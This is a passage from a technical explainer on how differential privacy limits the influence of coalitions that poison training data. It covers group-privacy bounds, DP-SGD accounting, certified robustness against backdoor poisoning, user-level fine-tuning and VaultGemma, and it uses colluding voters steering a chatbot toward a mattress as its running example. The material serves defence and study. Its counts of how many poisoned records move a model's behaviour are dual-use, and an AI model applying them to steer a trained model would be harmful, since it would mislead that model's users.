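An attacker must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε records to divide the cost by τ. The cost can be, for example, half the squared distance between the trained model's parameters and those of a model the attacker wants, or the trained model's average error on a set of questions to which the attacker has chosen the answers.

The theorem also covers an attacker who only wants to spoil the model. Ma and colleagues treat the model's error as a negative cost and show that k records can multiply the average error by at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, ten records could raise an average error of 2% to at most 5.4%.

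With δ above zero, the theorem needs an upper limit B on the cost, and it becomes

$$J_k\ge\max\left\{e^{-k\varepsilon}\left(J+\frac{B\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)-\frac{B\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},\;0\right\}.$$

The subtracted term eventually pulls the bound down to zero. Suppose a model trained on honest data fails to recommend the mattress in 90% of the relevant conversations, so that J = 0.9 and B = 1. At ε = 0.1, the attacker needs at least the following numbers of records.

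| Reduction of the average cost | Records, δ = 0 | Records, δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| To one half | 7 | 7 |
| To one tenth | 24 | 24 |
| To one thousandth | 70 | 69 |
| To one millionth | 139 | 114 |
| To zero | impossible | 115 |

The two columns agree for modest goals and differ only when the attacker wants near-perfect success, because the allowance is then as large as the remaining cost. The numbers are minimums, so with 115 records the theorem no longer rules out a cost of zero, but it does not guarantee that the attacker can reach it. The attacks that Ma and colleagues tried fell well short of what the theorem permits.

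### What a coalition gains by lying

The first section showed that one judge can gain at most 2ε by lying, when utility (satisfaction with the model) is scored from 0 to 1. McSherry and Talwar proved a slightly sharper limit of e^ε − 1 in 2007, because one false report multiplies average utility by at most e^ε, and utility is at most 1. This limit holds whatever the judge prefers and whatever the other judges report, so telling the truth is what economists call an approximately dominant strategy.

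For a coalition of k, the factor is e^(kε), and each member gains at most e^(kε) − 1. McSherry and Talwar also apply the theorem to the sum of the members' utilities, which can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε). Side payments from members who gain much to members who gain little don't change this bound, because they leave the sum unchanged.

The bound e^(kε) − 1 passes 1 at k = 0.69/ε, or about seven members at ε = 0.1. Beyond that it rules out nothing, because a score between 0 and 1 can't rise by more than 1. This happens partly because of how the proof compares the average scores before and after the lie. In *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, Roth (2014) starts from the average after the lie and finds that a single liar gains at most ε. The same steps for k liars give a bound of 1 − e^(−kε), which never reaches 1. The ceiling derived above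 for probabilities also holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1, because the theorem applies both to the score and to 1 minus the score. It limits each member's gain to tanh(kε/2). At kε = 1, the three bounds are 1.72, 0.63 and 0.46.

Roth warns that the multiplicative form of the guarantee fails if utilities can be negative, because an average can then change from zero to a nonzero value, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The absolute gain is still limited. For utilities between −1 and 1, Nissim and Xiao's *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* treats the positive and negative parts separately and limits one liar's gain to 2(e^ε − 1).

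Privacy budgets also add up across runs if the company trains a new model on the same people's reports every month. After a year at ε = 0.01 per run, the budget is 0.12 for one person and 0.12k for a coalition of k people. Pai and Roth regard this gradual weakening as an advantage over strategyproof methods, whose protection may disappear when someone combines two of them.

### When can joint lying pay?

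Suppose ε = 0.01 and each judge who lies loses 0.05 on the same scale from 0 to 1, perhaps because the company sometimes checks votes and withholds payment for bad ones. A single liar gains at most about 0.01, so lying alone is never worthwhile. The simple bound, e^(kε) − 1, rules out a net gain from joint lying by fewer than five judges. The sharper bound, tanh(kε/2), rules it out for fewer than eleven.

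These thresholds assume the outcome that is easiest to shift. Suppose instead that the members care only about whether the company ends up with a mattress-recommending model, and that honest data would produce one with probability 1%. Then k members can raise each member's average utility by at most 0.01 × (e^(kε) − 1). For this to exceed 0.05, e^(kε) must exceed 6, which takes at least 180 members. There are 500 mattress voters, so the bound doesn't keep their gain below 0.05, even at this small ε.

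Their agreement is unstable, however, because the limit on a single liar's gain holds whatever the other judges do, even when 499 others are already lying. A member who secretly votes honestly avoids a loss of 0.05 and gives up a gain of at most 0.01, so every member would rather leave the lying to the others. To hold together, the coalition has to see how its members vote so that it can punish those who defect or pay those who comply. A secret ballot would make both difficult.

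One person who controls all 500 accounts has no such problem, but bears the full cost and benefits only once. Since tanh(kε/2) is never more than kε/2, each false vote adds at most ε/2, or 0.005 here, to the operator's average utility. If a false vote costs 0.05, the operator loses by buying any number of them. Whether buying votes is worthwhile depends on their cost relative to the stake. If the right model is worth $1 million to a mattress company, a false vote could be worth up to $5,000 to it, and creating an account probably costs far less.

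### If no report matters, why tell the truth?

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, were the first to raise the drawback mentioned in the first section, that any report is nearly as good for the person making it as an honest one. They add that lying is sometimes strictly better than telling the truth, if only slightly, and that the organiser can get a poor result when everyone lies. In a large group, many lies that each gain the liar almost nothing can add up to a large error.

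The objection is weaker when a person's report has consequences for that person. Roth and Pai both discuss a software seller who uses a private procedure to set one price for everybody, based on what buyers say they would pay. If the seller holds buyers to their statements, a buyer who exaggerates may have to pay more than the software is worth to them. This risk gives buyers a reason not to lie, and the private procedure still leaves them almost no reason to lie to influence the price.

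When there are only two options, people may need no extra incentive to vote honestly. Nissim and Xiao consider an election in which the organiser adds Laplace noise to the difference between the two candidates' votes. For any draw of the noise, a false vote either leaves the winner unchanged or makes the voter's less preferred candidate win. People who care only about who wins therefore never gain by lying, and neither does a coalition whose members all want the same winner. But an incentive to be honest wouldn't stop the mattress voters if the company asked which of two models they wanted, because they would sincerely vote for the mattress. The limit on steering still applies to them, because it doesn't depend on whether a vote is sincere.

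Nissim and colleagues offer a more general reply. The organiser runs the private procedure with a high probability, 1 − q. With the remaining probability q, the organiser draws an outcome at random, without using the reports, and then holds each participant to whatever choice would be best for them if their report were true. Lying can't benefit a participant in this second case, because nobody can influence the draw, and it may hurt them. If the average loss from lying in this case is at least L, truth-telling is exactly optimal as long as qL ≥ 2ε.

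In one of their examples, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes, and each candidate then attends whichever of the two they prefer. A candidate might falsely rank their second choice last to improve the chances of their first. Under the new scheme, the government occasionally picks two programmes at random and assigns candidates according to their stated rankings. Suppose a candidate's first choice is worth 1, the second ½ and the third 0. A third of the time, the random draw leaves only the second and third choices, and a candidate who lied has to attend the third. Lying therefore loses the candidate an average of L = ½ × ⅓ = 1/6 per random draw, and with ε = 0.001 the government needs a random draw in at least 1.2% of cases.

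The loss can be much smaller than this. In a pricing example by Nissim and Xiao, prices run from one cent to a dollar. When the seller draws the price at random, a buyer who misstates their valuation by one cent may lose only $0.00005 on average. If the seller draws the price at random 5% of the time, exact truthfulness requires an ε below about 0.00000125, even for buyers who don't mind what the price reveals about them. By Wu's rule, an ε that small is useful only with far more than 800,000 buyers.

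Nissim and colleagues state their theorem for one person who lies without coordinating with others. It extends to coalitions, but deterring larger ones requires choosing at random more often. In the retraining example, the random draw imposes the same loss on each liar however many lie together, while the possible gain per member grows to about kε/2 for a group of k. If the government chooses q so that qL is exactly 2ε, groups of up to four can't gain by lying. To deter a group of 100 at ε = 0.001, it would have to choose the programmes at random in about 23% of cases.

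The scheme also loses privacy, as *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (Huang and Kannan, 2012) points out, because holding people to their reports can reveal what they reported. The limit on steering still holds, because the random branch chooses the outcome independently of the reports. Huang and Kannan keep both truthfulness and privacy by charging each participant a payment that depends on how their report affects everyone else, set so that honesty is exactly optimal for each individual.

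Neither remedy fits the mattress voters well. A company could occasionally give each judge a personal chatbot tuned to that judge's own votes, so that anyone who had voted carelessly would have to use a bad one. But the mattress voters want to change the chatbot that everybody else uses, so getting a personal one that recommends their mattress would hardly bother them.

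## How much tighter are bounds computed for DP-SGD itself?

A bound computed from DP-SGD's own sampling and noise can limit coalitions a few times larger than the group privacy theorem can using only the run's ε and δ. Part of the gain comes from how batches are sampled. If each record enters a batch with probability 1%, members of a coalition of 20 rarely influence the same step, because 82% of batches contain none of their records, 17% contain one, and under 2% contain two or more.

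The group theorem uses only ε and δ, which don't describe how records are grouped into batches. It therefore has to hold even for a procedure with the same ε and δ that always puts all 20 records in one batch. The rest of the gain comes from using the whole distribution of the privacy loss, as the Gaussian formula in the second section does.

### Counting the coalition's records in each step

Ganesh starts from J, the number of coalition records in one step's batch. Each of the coalition's k records enters the batch independently with probability γ, so J is binomial. Clipping limits each gradient to length C, so the coalition can move the sum of gradients by at most JC, which happens when all its gradients have length C and point the same way.

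Take C as the unit of length, look only along the coalition's direction, and subtract what the honest records contribute. Without the coalition, the noisy sum follows a bell curve P centred at zero. With it, the centre is J, which varies from step to step, so the sum follows a mixture of bell curves Q:

$$P=\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Q=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\gamma^j(1-\gamma)^{k-j}\,\mathcal N(j,\sigma^2).$$

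Ganesh proves that k added records cannot make a step's results easier to tell apart than P and Q, whatever those records and the honest data contain.

The privacy loss of one step is ln(Q(y)/P(y)), where y is the noisy sum. Every step uses fresh sampling and noise, so the losses of T steps add up like independent random numbers, and repeated numerical convolution gives the distribution of their total, L. For any ε, the group's δ is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)). A second calculation with P and Q swapped covers coalitions that remove records. The method gives the group's whole curve of ε and δ and avoids the numerical problems with tiny values of δ.

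Ganesh's test case is a run on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images, with 2,000 steps, a sampling rate of 1% and δ = 0.000001. The group's ε stays close to k times the ε of one record, even where it reaches about 50, while the ε from the group theorem grows exponentially over the same range. At σ = 1, the privacy library returned an infinite ε from k = 9 onwards, but the direct calculation at k = 9 gives roughly nine times the value for one record. However, the improvement is largest where ε is large, and an ε in the tens hardly limits a coalition's influence, even if it is exact.

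These numbers are the best possible without further assumptions, at least when an observer sees the model after every step. Ganesh shows this with a one-parameter model in which the coalition's gradients always equal −1 and all other gradients are zero. A company usually releases only the final model, which might reveal less, but Ganesh conjectures that the difference is marginal or zero for neural networks. A real coalition may still have less influence than the bound allows, because the gradients of its records tend to shrink as the model learns the pattern in those records.

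The mattress voters replace records, which removes a push in one direction and adds a push in the other. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) derives tight bounds for any combination of insertions and removals. Both P and Q are then mixtures, one centred at the number of removed records the step would have drawn and the other at minus the number of inserted records it draws. For k replaced records, the average distance between the centres is 2kγ per step instead of kγ.

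Their experiments also show how small gaps build up over many steps. With σ = 5 and a sampling rate of 0.1%, the general theorem is nearly exact for a single step. But a company that wants to guarantee ε = 2 and δ = 0.000001 to groups of 16 has to stop training before 100 steps if it converts the one-record guarantee afterwards. The joint analysis of Schuchardt and colleagues allows more than 1,000 steps. They also trained a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the extra steps can make it much more accurate.

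### A Gaussian approximation

For many runs, a formula that fits on one line comes close to the numerical result. Over T steps, k added records enter batches about kγT times in total, so they can push the model by about kγT. The noise of T independent draws has a standard deviation of σ√T. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the coalition's push is

$$\mu_k\approx\frac{k\gamma T}{\sigma\sqrt T}=\frac{k\gamma\sqrt T}{\sigma}.$$

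The run then behaves like a single release of a number with Gaussian noise, and the ceiling on an outcome of probability x is Φ(Φ⁻¹(x) + μₖ), as in the second section. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (van Dijk and Nguyen, 2023) gives the value of μ for one record as √(mE/N)/σ, where N is the number of records, m the batch size and E the number of passes over the data. Since γ = m/N and T = EN/m, this equals γ√T/σ. For a group of k records, the paper multiplies this value by k, using the rule of Dong and colleagues.

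The approximation needs a large dataset, many steps and a σ that isn't too small. For one added record, the exact limit has √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) in place of 1/σ, which is 2% larger at σ = 4, 31% larger at σ = 1 and more than three times as large at σ = 0.5. The average number of coalition records in a batch, kγ, should also be small compared with σ. Otherwise the noise doesn't fully hide how that number varies from batch to batch, which makes the coalition easier to detect. Such approximations are also least accurate for very rare outcomes, which depend on the far tails of the distribution. A company that wants a guarantee rather than an estimate should run the numerical calculation.

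Abadi and colleagues used an example run with γ = 1%, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.00001, for which their accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26. For the same run, the approximation gives a shift of 0.01 × 100/4 = 0.25 standard deviations for each added record and 0.5 for each replaced one. The table shows how far a coalition could raise the probability of an outcome that has a 10% probability on honest data.

| Records | Added, group theorem | Added, Gaussian | Replaced, group theorem | Replaced, Gaussian |
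|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 15% | 93% | 22% |
| 2 | 93% | 22% | 99.4% | 39% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 49% | no limit | 89% |
| 10 | no limit | 89% | no limit | 99.99% |

The ceiling is about 22% for one replaced record, so the run protects fairly well against a single dishonest judge, which a reader would not expect from its ε.

It does not protect against many more than that. A coalition needs σ/(γ√T) added records to reach a shift of one standard deviation, which can move a probability by up to 38 percentage points. Here, that takes four added records or two replaced ones. The 500 mattress voters would have a nominal shift of 250 standard deviations, and no refinement of the accounting will turn that into a useful limit. The number of passes over the data matters more. If the company used each judgement about once instead of 100 times, by training for 100 steps instead of 10,000, the shift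 per record would fall by a factor of ten, and a coalition would need 40 added or 20 replaced records to reach one standard deviation.

The guarantee also depends on how the software draws batches. Many companies use batches of a fixed size, so each coalition record in a batch replaces an honest one. Each such record then counts twice in Ganesh's bound, and the company needs about twice the noise for the same guarantee.

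### Does influence grow with k or with √k?

These bounds all grow in proportion to k. *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) proves one that grows only with √k. Its algorithm shuffles the records before each pass and splits them into separate batches, so training uses every record exactly once per pass. It also combines each batch's gradients before clipping, so a batch with ten coalition records can move the model no further than a batch with one.

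In one pass, k records can affect at most k batches. Let σ be the noise relative to the largest change that an altered batch can make, so that each affected batch contributes a shift of at most 1/σ. The batches have independent noise, and independent shifts combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Over E passes there are at most kE affected batches, and the total shift is at most

$$\sqrt{kE}/\sigma.$$

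This doesn't contradict the linear formula, because both are upper limits and the √k limit is much higher for small k. van Dijk and colleagues assume an observer who knows which batches contain the coalition's records, while the analysis of DP-SGD relies on the observer not knowing this. Since E = γT, the linear formula equals k√(γE)/σ, which is smaller than √(kE)/σ when k is below 1/γ. At k = 1/γ, the coalition has an average of one record per batch.

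With γ = 1%, E = 100 and σ = 4 in these units, one record has a shift of 0.25 under the linear formula and 2.5 under the √k formula. For 25 records, the shifts are 6.25 and 12.5. At 100 records, both formulas give 25, and neither restrains the coalition. Batch clipping has an advantage for larger coalitions, because every batch is already affected and the shift stops growing. But clipping limits the honest records in a batch in the same way, so adding enough noise to hide such a coalition would also hide the honest signal.

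In a disclaimer added to the paper, Van Dijk and colleagues explain that their assumption gives up much of the protection from random sampling and that their result doesn't improve on existing work. Batch clipping had little effect on accuracy in their tests. At σ = 2, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.5% with batch clipping and 71.1% with ordinary DP-SGD. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was 98.3% and 98.4% respectively.

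### Certificates for a single prediction

Privacy bounds can also provide a certificate, which is a proof that a particular prediction would have been the same if an attacker had altered up to R records. The certificate applies to a voting classifier, for which the company trains many models on the same data with the same private procedure, each with fresh sampling and noise, and returns the answer that most of them produce.

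Suppose there are two possible labels, and a run of training produces a model that chooses the leading label with probability p. The other label then has probability 1 − p. Write δ_R(ε) for the group's δ at a given ε when R records change. After the change, the other label's probability is at most e^ε(1 − p) + δ_R(ε), and this is true for every ε on the curve. The answer therefore can't change if, for at least one ε,

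$$e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)+\delta_R(\varepsilon)<\tfrac12.$$

With δ = 0 and a budget of ε per record, the condition becomes R < ln(1/(2(1 − p)))/ε. With the Gaussian approximation it becomes

$$R<\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\mu},$$

where μ = γ√T/σ is the shift per record. If there are more than two labels, the same condition is sufficient when 1 − p stands for all the other labels together.

If an attacker has altered at most R records, the honest dataset differs from the company's by at most R alterations, so the certificate covers it and the classifier gives the answer it would have given on honest data. The company doesn't need to know which records are false or have an honest dataset for comparison. The classifier's answer may still be wrong, so papers report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the classifier gets right and for which the certificate holds at a given R.

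*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena et al., 2026) computes these certificates for DP-SGD from the full curve, treating additions and removals separately. An attacker with R alterations could add R records, remove R, or mix the two, which makes R + 1 cases. The paper calculates a curve for each case and checks the condition on each. A single curve for all the cases would have to take the largest δ at every ε, which could describe an attack worse than any real one. Separating the cases matters most when noise is low. Where the Gaussian approximation is good, all the cases have nearly the same curve.

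They trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with σ = 3 and batches of 128, and report results after eight passes over the data. For CIFAR-10, these settings give a shift of about 0.048 per added or removed record. The Gaussian formula certifies the answer for an image against 26 alterations among the 50,000 training images if 90% of models agree on it, and against 48 if 99% agree. For MNIST, the numbers are 29 and 53 among 60,000. Replacing a record counts as two alterations, so the number of replacements covered is half as large. More passes also lower these numbers, because the shift per record grows with the square root of the number of passes.

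Saxena and colleagues obtain higher certified accuracies for DP-SGD than they get from a corrected version of an earlier method by Liu and colleagues (2023). Liu and colleagues had assumed that R altered records could together move the sum of gradients no further than one record can, but R records can move it R times as far. The corrected formula is valid but very cautious, because it treats every batch that contains at least one altered record as if it contained all R. With 50 altered records and the CIFAR-10 sampling rate, 12% of batches contain at least one, so the formula uses an average of six altered records per batch, when the true average is 0.13.

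The classifiers started from a network that others had trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and the certificate doesn't cover tampering with ImageNet. Showing that p is high also requires training many models. If 100 models all agree, one can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 93.3%, which certifies a CIFAR-10 answer against 31 alterations. With 1,000 unanimous models the number rises to 51, and with 10,000 to about 67, so a hundred times as much training roughly doubles the size of the coalition the certificate covers.

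This is practical for the small image classifiers used in the experiments. A company with a chatbot would have to tune hundreds of copies and run every question through all of them, and each question would need a short list of possible answers so that the copies could vote. A single deployed model gets no certificate, because privacy limits only the probability of a bad result.

In federated learning the same reasoning can count people instead of records. Xie and colleagues certify predictions against k malicious users, with the user as the privacy unit, so that someone who sends a thousand false records still counts as one. Let A and B be the probabilities of the leading label and the runner-up. By the closed form of the group theorem, the leader stays ahead if

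$$k<\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{A+a}{B+a},\qquad a=\frac{\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, this condition covers ten users. It is as loose as the group theorem it comes from.

### Voting by models with separate data

Partition voting gives certificates without noise. The company splits its data into N separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one ordinary model on each part, and takes the majority answer. An altered record changes only the part that contains it, so R altered records affect at most R of the N models. Each affected model can switch its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. The answer cannot change as long as 2R is smaller than the gap.

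Saxena and colleagues describe this as a kind of privacy. If the company picked one of the N parts at random and used only the model trained on it, R altered records could change the probability of any outcome by at most R/N. This guarantee has ε = 0 and δ = R/N, like the lottery among judges in the first section. The guarantee is weak for privacy but works well for voting, because the company counts votes from all N models and an attacker who controls a few models gets only their votes.

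The table compares how many alterations each method certifies for a CIFAR-10 image at the same level of agreement. The DP-SGD column uses the Gaussian formula with the settings above, and the other column assumes 100 parts and two competing labels.

| Models that agree | DP-SGD | Partition voting, 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 14 | 24 |
| 90% | 26 | 39 |
| 99% | 48 | 48 |

Partition voting is better when agreement is moderate, and its vote counts are exact, so 100 models are enough. But 100 parts can certify at most 49 alterations, while DP-SGD reaches 64 if 99.9% of models agree. The levels of agreement may also differ in practice, because each model in partition voting learns from only 500 images, whereas every DP-SGD model learns from all 50,000 with noise. Using more parts raises the maximum but leaves each model with less data. To withstand 500 altered judgements, the mattress company's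 rival would need at least 1,001 parts with about 100 judgements each, and all the models would have to agree.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) adds noise to the data instead of the training steps. Each model trains on a random sample of the records, with random changes to the images and sometimes to the labels. As in Ganesh's analysis, the number of corrupted records in a sample is binomial, and the bound averages over that number. The method can also use limits on how much an attacker changes each image, and it covers attackers who also alter the test image. When classifying handwritten ones and sevens, it certified over 45% of test images after attackers had slightly altered 2% of the training images. An earlier method that adds noise without sampling certified nothing useful when more than 0.5% were altered.

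That 2% is a far larger share than the 0.1% or so in the DP-SGD examples, but it depends on the alterations being small. On the full set of digits, doubling the permitted change to each image removed almost all the benefit over plain sampling. Adding noise to the labels helped only in tasks with two classes. The method again takes a lot of computation, as Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Limiting the size of each change would also do little against the mattress voters, since a vote has only two values and a false one is already the largest possible change.

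## Which coalition sizes do budgets in pretraining and fine-tuning constrain?

Published privacy budgets constrain coalitions of one to a few dozen privacy units, in datasets of thousands to billions of units. The number of people in such a coalition depends on what counts as a unit.

### One person, many records

Under a guarantee for single records, a person who supplies m records has a group loss of mε. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tune language models on emails from Enron, a bankrupt American energy company. The dataset has roughly 18,000 senders. The median sender accounts for two records, the average for 13 and the most prolific for 5,049. If ε = 1 for each record, the median sender has a group loss of 2 and could raise an outcome's probability from 10% to at most 74%. For a sender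 with 13 records, the group theorem gives no useful limit. The dataset also includes a separate record for each recipient of an email, so a sender could gain influence just by copying in more colleagues.

Some guarantees limit the unit by time or type of contribution. According to *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the blogger Ted, Google looks for new words to add to its phone keyboard under a guarantee of ε = 0.32 per word. Each user can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days, for a group loss of about 19. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a prompt as the unit, so a person who writes a hundred prompts counts as a coalition of a hundred.

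A record can also belong to several people. An email may contain secrets of both its sender and its recipients, so Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) attribute it to all of them in *It's My Data Too*. Their guarantee covers a change to the text of every email that one person sent or received. To achieve it, they train on a subset of the emails in which nobody appears more than a fixed number of times. Finding the largest such subset is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known, but a simple greedy selection did about as well as the alternatives in most of their tests.

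This guarantee treats the record of who wrote to whom as fixed. A coalition that sends honest users thousands of extra emails changes that record, so the guarantee doesn't formally cover it. The extra emails could also use up the honest users' places in the training set. A stricter definition that accounts for adding or removing a person and all their connections would cover such a campaign, but Ganesh and colleagues report that current algorithms for it wouldn't scale even to modest models. They consider practical attacks on their own method unlikely, though they are referring to privacy attacks.

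### Two ways to protect a whole user

Chua and colleagues compare two ways to extend a privacy guarantee from records to users. Group privacy conversion caps the number of records kept from each user, then trains with ordinary DP-SGD, adding enough noise to protect a group of that size. Per-user clipping instead samples users at random for each training step, averages the gradients of several records from each one, and clips each average to a maximum norm, C. This limits a user's total contribution to the step to C, whether they supplied ten records or ten thousand.

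Chua and colleagues tested both on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using two datasets, the Enron emails and a set of book summaries. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Budget per sender | Group conversion, Enron | Per-user clipping, Enron |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| ε = 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| ε = 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| ε = 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |

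Per-user clipping was better in every row, but by less than 1%. On the book summaries, it was better at the three smaller budgets and slightly worse at ε = 8. Training on the emails without noise gave a perplexity of about 19, so the choice between the two methods affects perplexity much less than the decision to protect users at all.

Group conversion came this close partly because the accounting improved. An earlier version of the comparison used the general group theorem. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) then applied the sampling analysis from the previous section to each user's records, and Chua and colleagues adopted this calculation.

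Charles and colleagues also ran a larger comparison, using a model with 350 million parameters and giving each method the same amount of computation. On a dataset of 136 million posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, per-user clipping did at least as well in every setting. On CC-News, a dataset of 708,241 news articles where the privacy unit was the web domain, per-user clipping did better in many settings, mainly those with enough computation for large batches.

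Clipping each user's average gradient shortens a coalition member's more than an honest user's, because an honest user's records are more varied. Suppose 16 records from one honest user have gradients of equal length that point in unrelated directions. Their average is only about a quarter as long as each gradient, so the company can set a lower clipping limit and add less noise. A coalition member's gradients all point the same way, so their average keeps its full length, and clipping cuts it to the limit that suits honest users.

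A follow-up, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), advises companies that use group conversion to limit each user's records to the median number per user, which is about 128 for Stack Overflow. The most prolific users then lose most of their posts, but training no longer needs noise to hide those posts.

The choice of unit could matter a great deal for propaganda. A network that publishes 40,000 articles on 100 domains is a coalition of 40,000 if the unit is an article and of 100 if the unit is a domain. But the network can easily register more domains, just as a person can easily open more email accounts. A per-user guarantee limits how much one account can affect the model, so a person with 50 accounts counts as a coalition of 50.

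### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 770 English words. Training took 100,000 steps with an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The guarantee for one sequence is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10).

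The group theorem gives a black-box bound from ε and δ alone. Seven is a natural group size, because the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times and the guarantee counts each copy separately. For seven sequences, the group loss is 14 and the allowance is about 0.00002. An outcome that was impossible on honest data therefore remains very unlikely, but one with a one-in-a-million chance could become almost certain. At ten sequences the allowance is 0.008, and from 13 sequences on, the bound is vacuous.

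The settings of the run allow a tighter estimate, using the Gaussian approximation from the previous section. This is a new estimate and not a figure from Google. It assumes that the dataset consists of all 13 trillion tokens in the training mixture, or about 12.7 billion sequences. A given sequence then enters each batch with probability γ ≈ 0.000041, and training uses it about four times in all. Because σ is small, the version of the formula with √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) is the right one:

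$$\mu=\gamma\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{e^{1/\sigma^2}-1}\approx 0.0129\times 3.63\approx 0.047.$$

Each added sequence can therefore shift the outcome by at most about 0.047 standard deviations, and a coalition needs about 21 sequences to reach one standard deviation. The simpler factor 1/σ would give 48 sequences, which is too optimistic at this noise level.

The table compares the two calculations for an outcome with a 10% probability on honest data.

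| Added sequences | Black-box bound | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 11% |
| 2 | 98% | 12% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 17% |
| 13 | no limit | 25% |
| 21 | no limit | 38% |
| 50 | no limit | 86% |
| 100 | no limit | 99.97% |

The difference is much larger than in the earlier example by Abadi and colleagues. If VaultGemma's privacy loss followed a bell curve with μ = 0.047, ε would be only about 0.26 at the same δ. The published value is 2 because of extremely rare events. When a sequence enters a batch, its push can exceed the noise multiplier of 0.614, but an observer doesn't know which of the 100,000 steps used it. In roughly one run in ten billion, the noise in one of those steps adds a push of more than six standard deviations in the same direction, and that step alone reveals the sequence's presence. With δ near 10^(−10), ε has to cover such runs, and the group theorem then multiplies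 this ε by k.

For outcomes that aren't extremely rare, the main uncertainty in the Gaussian estimate is the size of the dataset. A rough calculation of the rare events with 12.7 billion sequences gives ε ≈ 1.7, consistent with the published limit of 2. If the dataset were a quarter smaller, the same calculation would give exactly 2, and 16 sequences would be enough to cause a one-standard-deviation shift. Anyone with the exact settings can replace the estimate with a proper bound, since Google's open accounting library includes the group calculation that Chua and colleagues used.

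A single article can account for 21 sequences if the mixture repeats it. An article of 3,000 words fills about four sequences, so seven copies would fill 28. Most of the source datasets supplied a document fewer than three times, so an ordinary article of this length would fill eight at most. If each of the Pravda network's roughly 40,000 English articles in Common Crawl filled one sequence and Google filtered none of them out, the nominal shift would be about 1,900 standard deviations.

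To save computation, the software packs short documents together into one sequence and splits long ones across several, and the guarantee applies to the resulting sequences rather than to documents. Depending on how the software packs them, a new document may shift the boundaries of later sequences and so change many more sequences than it fills. Those other sequences would still contain mostly honest text, so this probably gives a coalition little useful influence, but the formal bound for k sequences wouldn't cover the change.

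In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that, under the guarantee, the model essentially can't supply a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. They add that a per-user guarantee would be better wherever a company can tell which data belong to whom, though companies can't do this for most web pages.

Sinha and colleagues at Google also tested whether the model repeats its training data. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training texts and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorised text, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some. This result is consistent with each sequence having a small influence, but it is little evidence about coalitions, because their members can write a thousand different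 pages that all recommend the same product.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and the privacy budgets are often larger. Chua and colleagues use ε from 0.5 to 8, and Charles and colleagues go up to 64. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this pressure to a tradeoff in which developers either spend more of the privacy budget than they would like or accept a mediocre model.

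With δ = 0.000001, the black-box bound for these budgets becomes vacuous at 15 units when ε = 1, six when ε = 3 and three when ε = 8.

With ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−9), the bound stops limiting coalitions at 22 units, which would be 0.12% of the Enron senders. In the set of book summaries, which has about 184 units, each a book, 22 units would be 12% of the data.

Recent papers try to improve the accuracy of private fine-tuning by training only part of the model. *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) selects which parts to train, and *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) restricts the updates to a smaller space. These methods give a more accurate model at the same ε and δ, so they don't change the black-box bound on coalitions. They help against coalitions only if the company gives up the added accuracy to use a smaller ε.

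The published values of ε also need some caution, because Chua and colleagues and Charles and colleagues both calculate the noise as if each batch were an independent random draw. Their software instead shuffles the data and goes through it in order, which can give weaker privacy. For CC-News, Charles and colleagues also calculated privacy as if the dataset had ten times as many domains as it does. They consider this reasonable for comparing methods, but warn against reporting guarantees based on shuffled batches for data that are actually sensitive.

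### Phone keyboards

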